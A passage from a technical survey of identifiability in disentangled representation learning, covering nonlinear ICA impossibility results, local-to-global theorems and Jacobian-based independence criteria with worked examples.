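Independence is also not necessary for disentanglement. Suppose that large squares tend to be blue, and that size s₁ and colour s₂ are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The code (s₁, s₂) is fully disentangled, but its latents are correlated. A definition that requires independence would therefore exclude it and allow the code (s₁, (s₂ − 0.6s₁)/0.8), whose latents are independent even though the second mixes colour with size.

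### The impossibility results

When the mixing can be nonlinear, the problem is no longer limited to Gaussian variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to express the observations through independent components.

Georges Darmois published the underlying construction in the early 1950s. To illustrate it, suppose we observe people's ages and heights. The first latent is a person's age percentile in the whole population. The second is their height percentile among people of the same age, as on a child's growth chart. At every age, the second latent is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is independent of the first, even though it depends on both age and height. We could also start with height, or with any smooth mixture of the two that, together with a second coordinate,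 determines both age and height. Each choice gives another pair of independent latents.

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, point out that the construction produces independent latents even when the true sources are dependent. An independent code is therefore no evidence that the factors behind the data were independent, or that the code recovers them.

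In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a version that applies directly to disentanglement. If two or more latents have a joint density that is the product of their individual densities, then infinitely many invertible maps from the set of possible latent values to itself leave the distribution unchanged. In each of these maps, every output depends on every input almost everywhere.

The proof turns any such distribution into the Gaussian case. For two latents that are uniform between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

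1. Convert each latent to the Gaussian value with the same percentile. The pair (0.5, 0.84) becomes about (0, 1).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, as in the Gaussian example, to get (0.71, 0.71).
3. Convert each number back to a percentile, which gives (0.76, 0.76).

If we start from (0.84, 0.84) instead, the result is (0.92, 0.5). Changing only the first latent changed both outputs, but the outputs are still independent and uniform.

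Let φ be one of these maps. The generators g and g∘φ produce the same distribution of images from the same distribution of factors. If g is injective, no injective decoder ĝ can be disentangled with respect to both. If g = ĝ∘h for a decomposable map h, then the corresponding map for g∘φ must be h∘φ, which mixes the factors. The images don't determine which generator produced them, so a method that uses only images must be wrong for at least one of the two.

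The theorem covers only latents with a product density, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for other densities. Gresele and colleagues note that, for independently drawn observations, no fixed distribution over the latents is enough, whether or not it is a product.

These results rule out a guarantee that rests on independence alone, but they don't show that learning must fail on a particular data set. They allow every possible generator, and g∘φ may be very unlike any process that produces real images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise notes that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution. One response is to restrict the generator. For example, Gresele and colleagues require small changes in different factors to move the observation in perpendicular directions, which rules out many of the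 counterexamples.

Under suitable conditions, more information about the data can also help determine the components up to their order and a separate function of each. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs of this for time series, where the components must be independent across time delays as well as at each moment, and for data with an extra label that changes each component's distribution.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Several methods penalise dependence between latents to make them independent. Stronger penalties generally reduced dependence in the noisy codes sampled during training, but dependence generally rose in the average codes that people use as the representation, except with one method.

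### Independence on the surface of images

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, also assumes independent latents but considers their density after decoding. An injective decoder maps the latents onto a surface in image space, and the density is reduced where the decoder stretches the latent space. Allen calls the decoder disentangled if the density on this surface is a product of one-dimensional densities, each produced by varying a single latent zᵢ, and the coordinates along the lines traced this way are independent.

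For smooth decoders, Allen proves that this is equivalent to two conditions holding almost everywhere. Small changes in different latents must move the image in perpendicular directions, and the distance the image moves per unit change in zᵢ must depend only on zᵢ.

The earlier generator g(s) = (s₁, s₁, s₁ + s₂, s₂, s₂), with independent standard Gaussian factors, fails this definition even though it is the true generator. A unit change in s₁ adds (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and a unit change in s₂ adds (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Each vector has length √3, so the product of the one-dimensional densities is the latent density divided by 3. But the vectors are not perpendicular, because both change the middle pixel, so a unit square of latents maps to an area of √8, or about 2.83. The density on the surface is therefore the latent density divided by √8, which does not match the product.

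The decoder rotated by 45 degrees satisfies Allen's definition but not Definition 2. Its latents add (0.71, 0.71, 1.41, 0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and √2. The product of the lengths is √8, as Allen's definition requires.

The definition adds a target that the distribution of images can determine. In the linear Gaussian case, the disentangled decoder is unique up to order and sign when the two lengths differ, as they do here. Allen proves a similar result for nonlinear decoders, provided the true generator also meets the two conditions. The paper also uses the definition to explain why variational autoencoders often disentangle. Adding separate noise to each latent tends to push the decoder towards the two conditions. On the images of hearts, ovals and squares, scores broadly rose with the strength of this effect when the noise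 was separate, but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated across latents.

However, the target may not match what anyone meant by the factors. Allen accepts this for the linear case and argues that the original latent axes do not affect the data. The target also depends on how we measure distances between images. If we double the scale of the first pixel, the latent axes that produce perpendicular directions are about 17 degrees from the original axes instead of 45. Definition 2 gives the same result at either scale, because rescaling the pixels changes g and ĝ in the same way.

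### Factors defined by experiments

Scientists often care about what a quantity lets them predict. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of actions, meaning experiments we can perform on a system, and the outcome of each. Unlike the transformations of Higgins and colleagues, these actions only reveal the factors and don't change them.

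Suppose an object has mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Another measures the force on it in an electric field of strength E, which is qE. A representation must assign each experiment a set of latents that is enough to predict the outcome. In a *minimal* representation, the outcome must also determine those latents through a continuous inverse, and the latents must be free to vary without redundancy.

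If we can perform either experiment alone or both together, (m, q) is minimal but (m, m + q) isn't, because predicting the electric force takes both of its latents, and one force can't determine two numbers. If we can't perform the electric experiment alone, (m, m + q) is minimal too. For m = 2 and q = 3 it gives (2, 5), from which we can predict both forces, and the two forces together determine both latents. Mass still has its own latent, but minimality no longer requires one for charge alone.

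The general theorem is that any two minimal representations agree on the latents that several allowed experiments have in common, up to an invertible map that doesn't involve the other latents. The proof assumes that the sets of possible codes are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two codes in a set stays inside it. When the experiments isolate each factor, as in the first case, the map between two minimal representations is decomposable.

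The factors we can recover depend on which outcome we record as well as which experiment we run. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues remark that recording the object's trajectory instead of the force would change the factors. All masses fall alike under gravity alone, and the path in an electric field depends on the charge-to-mass ratio q/m, so we could recover only that ratio from these trajectories.

The model, a variational autoencoder with a second encoder for the action, adds noise to the latents that an experiment doesn't need. The argument that training finds a minimal representation is heuristic, so the theorem guarantees disentanglement only if training does find one.

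The table applies each definition to the five-pixel generator with independent standard Gaussian factors. Every row uses the rotated code ((s₁ + s₂)/√2, (s₂ − s₁)/√2) and its matching decoder.

| Definition | What we must supply | Does the rotated code pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable map | the source factors | no |
| Symmetry | a group and its split into subgroups | no if the subgroups shift s₁ and s₂; yes if they shift s₁ + s₂ and s₂ − s₁ |
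| Operators on the whole code | a group and its subgroups | yes |
| Independent latents | the distribution of the codes | yes |
| Factorised density | the distribution of the latents and a distance between images | yes, and the unrotated code fails |
| Minimal action-induced representation | a set of experiments and their outcomes | no if one experiment measures s₁ and another s₂ |

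## When does disentanglement near every point hold for the decoder as a whole?

Proofs that a decoder must be disentangled usually use derivatives, so they show only that it is disentangled near each point. We need a further argument to show that a single decomposable map h satisfies g = ĝ∘h for all settings.

### Disentangled near every point

Matthes and colleagues define local disentanglement in Definition 11. Whenever a setting s\* and a code z\* give the same observation, there must be a neighbourhood U of s\* and a decomposable map h from U to Z such that h(s\*) = z\* and g = ĝ∘h on U. The map h and the assignment σ of factors to slots can both differ from pair to pair.

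To see how derivatives lead to such maps, suppose that g and ĝ have smooth inverses near every point. Then near any code we can write ĝ = g∘v, where v maps each code to the source factors that produce the same image. Under suitable conditions on how the factors affect the pixels, every source factor has a non-zero derivative with respect to only one slot at each code.

A lemma in the paper turns this into a statement about v itself, but only on a small box around the code. Suppose a factor responds only to slot 1. If two codes in the box agree in slot 1, we can join them by a path in the box along which slot 1 never changes. The factor has zero derivative along this path, so it has the same value at both ends. Outside the box there may be no such path, and the factor may then differ between codes that agree in slot 1, just as a function whose derivative is zero on two separate intervals can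 equal 0 on one and 5 on the other.

### The four conditions

Theorem 1 states that a locally disentangled decoder is disentangled if four conditions hold.

1. The set S of factor settings is *simply connected*. This means that it is path-connected and that we can shrink any loop in S to a point without leaving S. A disc has this property, but a ring does not, because a loop around the hole gets stuck.
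2. Every (K − 1)-slice of S, meaning the settings that share one factor's value, is path-connected.
3. The generator g is continuous and locally injective, so different settings that are close enough together give different observations. This allows identical balls but not a ball hidden behind another.
4. The decoder ĝ is a *covering map*. Every observation has a neighbourhood N such that the codes that decode into N form separate open sets, and ĝ maps each of these sets onto the whole of N, one-to-one and with a continuous inverse.

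A decoder that draws a robot arm from an angle counted over any number of turns is a covering map. Arm positions within one degree of the starting position come from angles within one degree of 0°, 360°, 720° and so on, and each of these intervals produces all of those positions. If we allow only angles strictly between 0° and 540°, the decoder still draws every position but is no longer a covering map, because the angles just above 0° produce positions on only one side of the start. If the code is then 530° and the arm turns forward by 20°, no code near 530° produces the new position.

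If S is convex and open, it meets the first two conditions. A decoder that is a homeomorphism onto the set of observations meets the fourth.

### Joining the local maps

The proof builds one map on the whole of S and then shows that it is decomposable.

1. Choose a setting and a code that give the same image. As the setting moves along a path, the image changes continuously, and because ĝ is a covering map the code can follow in exactly one way. Two paths to the same setting together make a loop. Since the loop can be shrunk to a point, both paths lead to the same code, and we can define h(s) as that code. Topologists call h a *lift* of g.
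2. Local disentanglement supplies a decomposable map near each setting s that also sends s to h(s). Starting from the same code and following the same images, this map and h must agree near s. So h is decomposable near every setting. (This step needs the local maps to be continuous. Definition 11 doesn't say so, but the maps that come from derivatives are.)
3. The assignment of factors to slots cannot change along a path. We cover the path with finitely many overlapping neighbourhoods on which h is decomposable. Suppose size feeds slot 1 in one neighbourhood and slot 2 in the next. Where they overlap, we change the size slightly and nothing else. Only slot 1 can change according to one neighbourhood's map, and only slot 2 according to the other's, so the code stays the same. The image then stays the same too, although g is locally injective.
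4. Finally, take two settings with the same size, where size feeds slot 1. They lie in one slice, so a path joins them along which the size is constant. Slot 1 cannot change anywhere on this path, so it has the same value at both ends and depends on size alone.

### Two arms with different scales

Suppose the images show a red ball and a blue ball that move up and down in separate columns. The red ball's height s₁ lies between 0 and 3, and the blue ball's height s₂ between 0 and 2. Whenever the red ball is between heights 1 and 2, the blue ball stays below 1. If we plot s₁ horizontally and s₂ vertically, S is shaped like a U. It is simply connected, but not all of its slices are path-connected. With the blue ball fixed at 1.5, the red ball can be below 1 or above 2 but cannot move between these ranges.

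Suppose the code consists of the two heights, except in the right arm of the U, where the red ball is above 2 and the blue ball is at 1 or higher. There the second slot holds 2s₂ − 1. The two formulas agree at s₂ = 1, so the code is continuous, and near every setting each slot depends on only one height. But the code (0.5, 1.5) puts the blue ball at 1.5, while (2.5, 1.5) puts it at 1.25, so changing only the red ball's slot moves the blue ball, even though both codes come from real settings. Each image has only one code, so no other choice of h avoids this.

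Lachapelle and colleagues construct a similar example with a connected set of codes. They also give an example in which the set has two separate pieces, and the map keeps the latents in order on one piece and swaps them on the other.

The two identical beads on a wire, at positions a and b, produce such a swap naturally. Suppose the decoder accepts only codes with the smaller position first. S consists of two separate pieces, one where a < b and the local map is (a, b), and one where b < a and the local map is (b, a). Step 3 of the proof has no path between the pieces along which to compare the assignments, and this decoder is locally disentangled but not disentangled. If it also accepts codes in the other order, h can be the identity and the decoder is disentangled, even though S is still in two pieces and the theorem doesn't apply.

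### Loops and the first version of the theorem

To see why simple connectedness is required, consider two robot arms on one axle that are always less than 90° apart. The factors are their directions θ₁ and θ₂, which are points on a circle. The decoder takes two real numbers that differ by less than 90 and draws the arms at those angles in degrees. It is a covering map and is locally disentangled, since near any setting we can recover its inputs by adding the same number of full turns to both directions. All the slices are also path-connected, because with one arm fixed, the other can sweep through an arc of 180°.

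But when both arms make a full turn together, the setting returns to its start while the code goes from (0, 0) to (360, 360). No decomposable map (a(θ₁), b(θ₂)) can fix this, even a discontinuous one. If a(0°) = 0, then b(80°) = 80, because the two numbers must differ by less than 90. Likewise, a(160°) = 160, b(240°) = 240, a(320°) = 320 and b(40°) = 400. But a(0°) = 0 also requires b(40°) = 40, so b would need two different values at 40°.

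In the first version of their paper, Matthes and colleagues' theorem required only a locally injective generator, a path-connected S and path-connected slices. The two arms meet all three, so the theorem was false as stated. The old proof correctly showed that σ is the same throughout S, but then assumed that the local maps agree wherever their neighbourhoods overlap. They can disagree, because near one setting of the arms one local map can return (0, 0) and another (360, 360).

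The old theorem could fail even if S was a full rectangle. Suppose the red and blue balls can take any combination of heights, and the decoder has two separate families of codes. One family covers blue heights below 1.1 and stores the red height s₁ in slot 1. The other covers blue heights above 0.9 and stores s₁ + 10 there. Every image has a code, and each local map either copies the heights or adds 10 to the red one. But slot 1 has to depend on the blue height, because it must be s₁ when the blue ball is low and s₁ + 10 when it is high. The covering condition rules out this decoder because each family of codes stops partway through the range of blue heights.

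The revision also corrected the result for partial disentanglement. If two of three factors share a slot, Step 4 must fix both and vary only the third. The old proof assumed this was possible whenever fixing a single factor left a path-connected set, although the same paper pointed out that it may not be. The final version explicitly requires path-connected slices for each group of factors that share a slot.

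### Do two balls in a plane qualify?

Matthes and colleagues argue that Theorem 1 applies to their scene with two identical balls because S is connected and either ball can move anywhere while the other stays still. The first version of the theorem required these conditions, but the final version also requires S to be simply connected, and this S is not. If we treat the balls as distinct points p and q in a plane, q can circle p once and return to where it started. The arrow from p to q then makes a full turn, and we cannot undo that turn by deforming the loop unless the points meet.

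In three-dimensional space, the loop could pass over p. Colour does not provide this third dimension, because balls of different colours still cannot overlap in the image.

Matthes and colleagues do offer a weaker condition in a remark after the proof. S need only be path-connected, provided that following the code around any loop in S brings it back to where it started. In symbols, this is

g₊π₁(S, s\*) ⊆ ĝ₊π₁(Z, z\*),

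where π₁ stands for the loops that start and end at the given point, counted as the same if one can be deformed into the other, and g₊ and ĝ₊ turn them into loops of images. The robot arms violate this condition.

Two points in a plane satisfy it. The paper doesn't check this, but it follows from local disentanglement if ĝ is a covering map.

1. Keep p still and move q once around it, letting the code follow. The point p feeds the same slot throughout, and that slot does not change because p does not move.
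2. Now start again, but keep q still and move p once around it in the same direction. This time the slot for q does not change.
3. In both loops the arrow from p to q makes one full turn, so we can deform one loop into the other, and both must end at the same code. That code agrees with the starting code in both slots, so it *is* the starting code.

Every loop in S can be deformed into one that repeats this loop some number of times, in one direction or the other. The code therefore returns to its starting value around every loop, and Matthes and colleagues' conclusion for two points is correct.

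The covering condition is still an assumption about the learned decoder. By the same remark, for a connected observation manifold, it holds if ĝ reaches every observation, has a continuous inverse near every code, and has the same finite number of codes for each observation. A decoder that accepts the two balls in either order has two codes per image. It would be difficult to check that a trained network has exactly two for every image.

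Another problem is that balls of nonzero size in a square frame violate the second condition. Let two balls have radius 1, so their centres must be at least 2 apart, and let the centres range over a large square with a corner at (0, 0). If we fix the first ball at (1.6, 1.6), the second can sit at the corner, about 2.26 away. But it cannot get out, because the first ball blocks the bottom edge from 0.4 to 2.8 and the left edge over the same range. The slice is therefore disconnected. As with the U, a locally disentangled decoder could use a slightly different scale for the first ball whenever the second is trapped behind it. Few images show a trapped ball, but they are enough to violate the condition.

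### Why additive decoders need less

Lachapelle and colleagues proved a local-to-global theorem in 2023 with no condition on slices or loops. Under their local definition, the Jacobian of v links each block of true factors to one learned block at every code, but the pairing may differ from code to code. To get global disentanglement from this, they assume that the set of training settings is path-connected, that both decoders are additive, and that every term in each sum is injective. When they trained additive decoders on data whose settings fell into disconnected regions, the disentanglement scores were lower.

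Their theorem does not require connected slices because additivity already relates codes that are far apart. In the U-shaped example, the codes (0.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5) have the same value in the second slot, but the decoder draws the blue ball at a different height for each. An additive decoder cannot do this, because the term that draws the blue ball receives only the second slot.

We could not detect the difference by checking derivatives. Near every code, the U-shaped decoder is a sum of one term per slot, so if we smooth the change of scale at height 1, all its mixed second derivatives are zero. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that zero mixed derivatives imply additivity for decoders defined on all of a Euclidean space, but the implication fails on a U-shaped set of codes.

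The argument for additive decoders is short. Write the true generator as g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) and the learned decoder as ĝ₁(z₁) + ĝ₂(z₂), with s₁ feeding slot 1. Since both give the same image,

ĝ₁(z₁) − g₁(s₁) = g₂(s₂) − ĝ₂(z₂).

Near any setting, the left side depends only on s₁ and the right side only on s₂, so both are constant there. Because S is path-connected, both sides equal the same constant image c everywhere in S, so ĝ₁(z₁) = g₁(s₁) + c. Since ĝ₁ is injective, s₁ determines z₁ throughout S, whatever the shape of the slices.

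The argument above never inverts g, so if ĝ is a covering map, it also works for identical balls, which Lachapelle and colleagues exclude. The individual terms can still be injective for identical balls, because each ball's position can be determined from its own term, even though the sum doesn't determine which ball is which. After any loop, s₁ returns to its starting value, so ĝ₁(z₁) does too, and because ĝ₁ is injective, so does z₁. Therefore, if S is path-connected, a locally disentangled additive decoder that has injective terms and meets the covering condition is disentangled as a whole for two identical balls of any size, including when one is trapped in a corner.

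## Which properties of a decoder guarantee disentanglement?

We can't check the condition g = ĝ∘h during training, because we don't have g. We can control the decoder through its architecture or an added penalty, but no property of the decoder guarantees disentanglement by itself. Suppose an observation has two pixels, one with brightness s₁ + s₂ and the other with brightness s₁ − s₂. The decoder ĝ(z) = z maps each latent to its own pixel and allows perfect reconstruction, yet both latents mix the factors. We need an assumption about the generator and a matching constraint on the decoder to exclude such cases.

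### The common pattern

Matthes and colleagues call factors *mechanistically independent* when they act on the observation separately, and they make this precise in several ways. Their theorems share one template, which their slides, *Mechanistic Independence for Identifiable Disentanglement*, put in a single line. A decoder is locally disentangled with respect to g if

- the source factors are independent in the chosen sense,
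- each source factor is *irreducible*, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller parts that are independent in the same sense, and
- the learned factors are independent in the same sense.

Both maps must also be smooth with smooth inverses near every point, the decoder must be able to produce every true observation, and there must be as many slots as factors. With fewer slots, the conclusion is local partial disentanglement. Some of the criteria below need further conditions.

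The requirements on the source factors are assumptions about the world that training can't make true. We can impose only the independence of the learned factors. The requirements don't restrict how often each setting occurs, so the factors may be strongly correlated as long as each can vary a little by itself. Theorem 1 can then extend the local result to the whole decoder.

### Factors that affect disjoint pixels

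The strictest criterion is Type D, for "disjoint". It requires that no pixel respond to two factors at once. For one-dimensional factors, this means

(∂gₙ/∂sᵢ) · (∂gₙ/∂sⱼ) = 0

for every pixel n, every setting, and every pair of different factors. For larger factors, the same must hold for every direction in which we can change them. A pixel may still respond to different factors at different settings, for example when one ball leaves a place and another arrives there later.

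With two one-dimensional factors, the proof is short.

1. Near any code, ĝ = g∘v for the map v from codes to source factors. Let a₁ and a₂ list the rates at which the pixels change with s₁ and s₂, and let c₁ and c₂ do the same for z₁ and z₂. By the chain rule, c₁ = b₁₁a₁ + b₂₁a₂ and c₂ = b₁₂a₁ + b₂₂a₂, where bᵢⱼ is the rate at which sᵢ changes with zⱼ.
2. Take a pixel that responds to s₁. There must be one, because g has a smooth inverse near this point. The pixel doesn't respond to s₂, so its entries in c₁ and c₂ are b₁₁ and b₁₂ times the same non-zero number. The learned factors are also Type D independent, so one of these entries is zero. Hence b₁₁ = 0 or b₁₂ = 0.
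3. By the same argument, a pixel that responds to s₂ gives b₂₁ = 0 or b₂₂ = 0.
4. Since v is invertible, so is the matrix of the bᵢⱼ. Each row therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and the two entries lie in different columns. Each source factor responds to one latent of its own.
5. Non-zero entries stay non-zero under small enough changes, so the pairing is the same at nearby codes. The lemma about small boxes then shows that each component of v depends on one latent, and the inverse of v is the decomposable map h.

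### Why factors must be irreducible

Suppose an image shows three lamps with brightnesses a, b and c, and each lamp lights one pixel. We treat the first two brightnesses as one factor, s₁ = (a, b), and the third as another, s₂ = c. These factors are Type D independent. A learner might instead use the slots z₁ = a and z₂ = (b, c), which are also Type D independent and allow perfect reconstruction. Each image has only one code, so h must map ((a, b), c) to (a, (b, c)). This map isn't decomposable, because both slots depend on s₁.

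Nothing in the images links the first lamp to the second. A factor is reducible of Type D if, at some setting, we can choose axes for it and divide them into two groups that affect disjoint sets of pixels. The pair (a, b) is reducible, but a one-dimensional factor never is.

We can also picture this as a graph with a node for each axis and an edge between two nodes when some pixel responds to both axes. Matthes and colleagues show that if the factors are Type D independent and irreducible, then for suitable axes the factors are the connected components of this graph, and no other choice of axes gives more components. The graph for the lamps has three components, so the images support three factors, not two.

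Irreducibility can hold by a narrow margin. When a square with slightly blurred edges moves sideways, the pixels along its left and right edges change, and when it moves vertically, those along the top and bottom change. Only the few pixels at the corners respond to both movements, so irreducibility depends on them. A ball's edge faces every direction, so most of its pixels respond to both coordinates whatever axes we choose. Because a trained network only approximates each pixel's value, irreducibility is probably more reliable for the ball's position than for the square's.

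The single square in the example so far doesn't satisfy Type D, because its size, colour and position all affect the pixels at its edge. Matthes and colleagues discuss scenes in which each factor is a whole object, with its position, shape and colour together in one slot. Even in these scenes, Type D excludes shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion, since each makes a pixel depend on two objects.

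### Overlapping sets of pixels

Type M, for "mutual non-inclusion", allows objects to share pixels. Let Ωₐ(s) be the set of pixels that respond to coordinate a at setting s. If a and b belong to different factors, Type M requires

Ωₐ(s) ⊄ Ω_b(s) and Ω_b(s) ⊄ Ωₐ(s),

so each coordinate must affect a pixel that the other does not. An object that is visible only through its reflection in another object can break this condition, because every pixel it affects may also respond to the object that reflects it. The single square breaks it too, since every pixel that responds to size also responds to colour.

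The sets Ωₐ depend on the axes we use within each factor, so Matthes and colleagues fix those axes in advance. Their theorem also requires the decoder's Jacobian to have no more non-zero entries than the generator's at matching points. It further requires a latent that mixes several source coordinates to affect every pixel that any of those coordinates affects, so that no effects cancel.

One of the matrices in the paper shows why the condition on cancellation matters. It describes three one-dimensional factors that act on six pixels:

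a₁ = (1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0)

a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, 0)

a₃ = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

Each pair of factors shares one pixel. If all three factors increase together, their effects on the shared pixels cancel, and the total effect is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose a linear decoder has three latents, with effects a₁, a₂ and this sum. Its Jacobian has nine non-zero entries, as many as the true decoder's, and no latent's set of pixels contains another's. Yet its third latent changes all three factors. Only the condition on cancellation excludes this decoder, because it requires the third latent to affect six pixels, and that latent affects only three. According to Matthes and colleagues, the condition usually holds when the generator is sufficiently nonlinear.

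The theorem extends a 2023 result by Yujia Zheng and Kun Zhang, whose "structural sparsity" is the same as Type M for one-dimensional factors. The new version allows factors with several dimensions and doesn't require them to be statistically independent.

### A sparsity gap

Type S builds the possibility of cancellation into the criterion. At each setting, we count the non-zero entries of the generator's Jacobian. Let ρ⁺(s) be the smallest count that we can reach with axes that keep the factors apart, and let ρ⁻(s) be the smallest with axes that mix them. Type S requires

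ρ⁺(s) < ρ⁻(s)

at every setting, so mixing the factors must always cost at least one entry.

In the linear example with five pixels, the effects of the two factors are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which have 6 non-zero entries in total. The 45-degree rotation has 9. The mixture with the fewest keeps one factor and replaces the other with their difference, (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), and it has 7. The factors are Type S independent because every mixture has more than 6 non-zero entries. They aren't Type D independent because they share the middle pixel.

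Two one-dimensional factors that each affect n pixels always have this gap if they share fewer than n/2, because a mixture that cancels every shared pixel still affects more than n others. The gap can also exist with more overlap if no mixture cancels all the shared pixels at once. In another of the paper's matrices, the two factors affect six pixels each and share four. The ratio between their effects is different at each shared pixel, so a mixture can cancel at most one of them. It therefore affects at least seven pixels, and the gap remains.

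Checking the factors in pairs isn't enough for Type S. In the six-pixel example, each pair passes, but the mixture of all three has nine entries, the same number as the true factors. If we change the first entry of a₃ from −1 to 1, the three shared pixels can no longer cancel together, and the factors pass as a group.

The single square shows how Type S can fail. This example leaves out colour, ignores the corners, and gives each edge m pixels. Changing the size while the centre stays fixed moves all four edges. Moving the centre sideways affects two edges, and moving it vertically affects the other two, for a total of 8m entries. If size is mixed with position, so that the square grows while its bottom left corner stays fixed, only the top and right edges move, and the total falls to 6m. These sparser axes describe the square by its size and corner, which is sensible but not disentangled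 with respect to size and centre, because the corner's position depends on both.

The theorem for Type S needs nothing beyond the common pattern, but nobody can efficiently train a network to satisfy the inequality. A rougher approach is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. In 2021, Travers Rhodes and Daniel Lee found that such a penalty helps variational autoencoders avoid arbitrary rotations, and Matthes and colleagues see their own theory as a justification for it. In the linear example, the sum is 6 for the true factors and about 7.07 for the rotation.

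### Additive decoders and higher derivatives

The last family of criteria, Type Hₙ, concerns interactions between factors and not which pixels they affect. Type H₂ requires

∂²gₙ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = 0

for every pixel n and every pair of different factors, so the effect of changing one factor must not depend on the other. On a box of settings, this makes the generator additive. An additive decoder satisfies the same condition whatever its weights, so the architecture alone makes the learned factors independent.

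Shadows violate Type H₂. If one ball shades another, the brightness of a shaded pixel is roughly the second ball's colour multiplied by the light that the first lets through, and this product has a non-zero mixed derivative. Partial occlusion and reflections generally violate Type H₂ too. Semi-transparent objects satisfy it only if their colours add exactly and light doesn't bend as it passes through them.

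For larger n, Type Hₙ requires every n-th derivative that involves both factors to be zero. A pixel with brightness s₁s₂ isn't Type H₂, because its mixed second derivative is 1, but it is Type H₃, because all its third derivatives are zero. Brady and colleagues introduced this idea in *Interaction Asymmetry*, where parts of the same object may interact in more complicated ways than parts of different objects. They express this by comparing derivatives of neighbouring orders. Matthes and colleagues require irreducible factors instead, so they don't need the derivatives of order n + 1. Calculating derivatives beyond the second takes too much compute for training.

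Under Type Hₙ, even a one-dimensional factor is reducible if the decoder's n-th derivative with respect to it is zero at some setting. For n = 2, this excludes the linear example, where the rotated decoder is still additive.

Nonlinearity isn't enough either. Consider the generator

g(s) = (s₁, s₂, s₁² + s₂²).

It is additive, and both factors have non-zero second derivatives. But if we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, the last pixel becomes z₁² + z₂² and the others stay sums of linear terms, so the entangled decoder is additive too. The theorem excludes this case by requiring *separability*. Roughly, this means that the n-th derivatives within one factor can't be reproduced from those within the other factors and from lower derivatives. Here both second derivatives are (0, 0, 2), so the condition fails. If s₁² and s₂² had separate pixels, the rotation would produce the term z₁z₂ and the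 decoder would no longer be additive. The paper's definition requires separability at only one setting, but its proof uses it at every setting, so it is safer to assume it everywhere.

For n = 2, this theorem includes the local result of Lachapelle and colleagues on additive decoders. They assume "sufficient nonlinearity", and Brady and colleagues assume "sufficient independence". Both conditions are slightly stronger than separability.

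Authors don't always use the term "additive decoder" for a plain sum. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the formula

ĝ(z) = α₁(z) ĝ₁(z₁) + … + α_K(z) ĝ_K(z_K),

where the weights αₖ often sum to 1. Because each weight can depend on every slot, one object can hide another, which is useful for real scenes. But the mixed derivatives then need not vanish, so the guarantee for Type H₂ doesn't cover these decoders.

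### How the criteria are related

| Type | Requirement for different factors | Image that breaks it | Earlier result it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | no pixel responds to both | a shadow falling on another object | Brady and colleagues (2023) |
| M | neither set of affected pixels contains the other | an object visible only in a reflection | Zheng and Zhang (2023) |
| S | mixing always adds non-zero entries | one square described by size and centre | Type D independence |
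| H₂ | mixed second derivatives vanish | one object partly hiding another | Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) |
| Hₙ, n > 2 | mixed n-th derivatives vanish | interactions that still vary at order n | Brady and colleagues (2024) |

Type D implies all the others. If at most one of two factors can change each pixel, every pixel's mixed derivative with respect to those factors is zero, which gives Type H₂. Differentiating again gives H₃ and so on. The sets of pixels that the two factors change are disjoint, so neither contains the other, which gives Type M. Because the sets share no pixels, mixing the factors can't cancel any entries and can only add nonzero ones, which gives Type S.

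Type S implies Type M if we choose the sparsest axes that keep the factors apart. To see why, suppose one coordinate's pixels all lie among those of a coordinate from another factor. We could add a little of the first coordinate's effect to the second's without affecting any new pixels, so the mixed axes would be just as sparse.

The theorem for Type S doesn't make the one for Type D unnecessary, because Type S permits more interaction between factors but requires more cohesion within each one. Parts of a factor that are independent under Type D are also independent under Type S, but a factor may split into independent parts under Type S and not under Type D.

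### Compositional contrast

Brady and colleagues introduced a penalty for Type D in 2023, which they call *compositional contrast*. For one-dimensional latents, it is

C(ĝ, z) = Σₙ Σ_{i<j} |∂ĝₙ/∂zᵢ| · |∂ĝₙ/∂zⱼ|,

with the lengths of the derivative vectors in place of the absolute values when slots are larger. It is zero exactly when no pixel responds to two slots.

In the linear example, only the middle pixel responds to both true factors, so the contrast is 1 × 1 = 1. With the 45-degree rotation, the second latent doesn't affect the middle pixel, but both latents change each of the other four pixels at a rate of about 0.71, so the contrast is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The penalty is lower for the true factors, although they aren't Type D independent.

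The comparison is fair because a rotation preserves area in the latent space. Without a limit on scale, a model could reduce the contrast by spreading out its codes, since doubling the range of every latent halves each derivative and divides the contrast by four. Matthes and colleagues therefore write the decoder as ABz and require the determinant of B to have absolute value at least q. They prove that the smallest contrast is then q and that only a B with one non-zero entry in each row and column reaches it, so minimising the contrast gives a disentangled decoder for this generator.

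This result doesn't extend to every Type S generator, because Type S is defined by counting non-zero entries, while the contrast also depends on their sizes. If the unshared pixels are ten times fainter, then a₁ = (0.1, 0.1, 1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0.1, 0.1). The true factors still have 6 non-zero entries and a contrast of 1, and the best mixture still has 7 entries. But replacing a₁ with a₁ − a₂ = (0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1), which leaves the determinant unchanged, lowers the contrast to 0.02, so the penalty strongly favours an entangled decoder.

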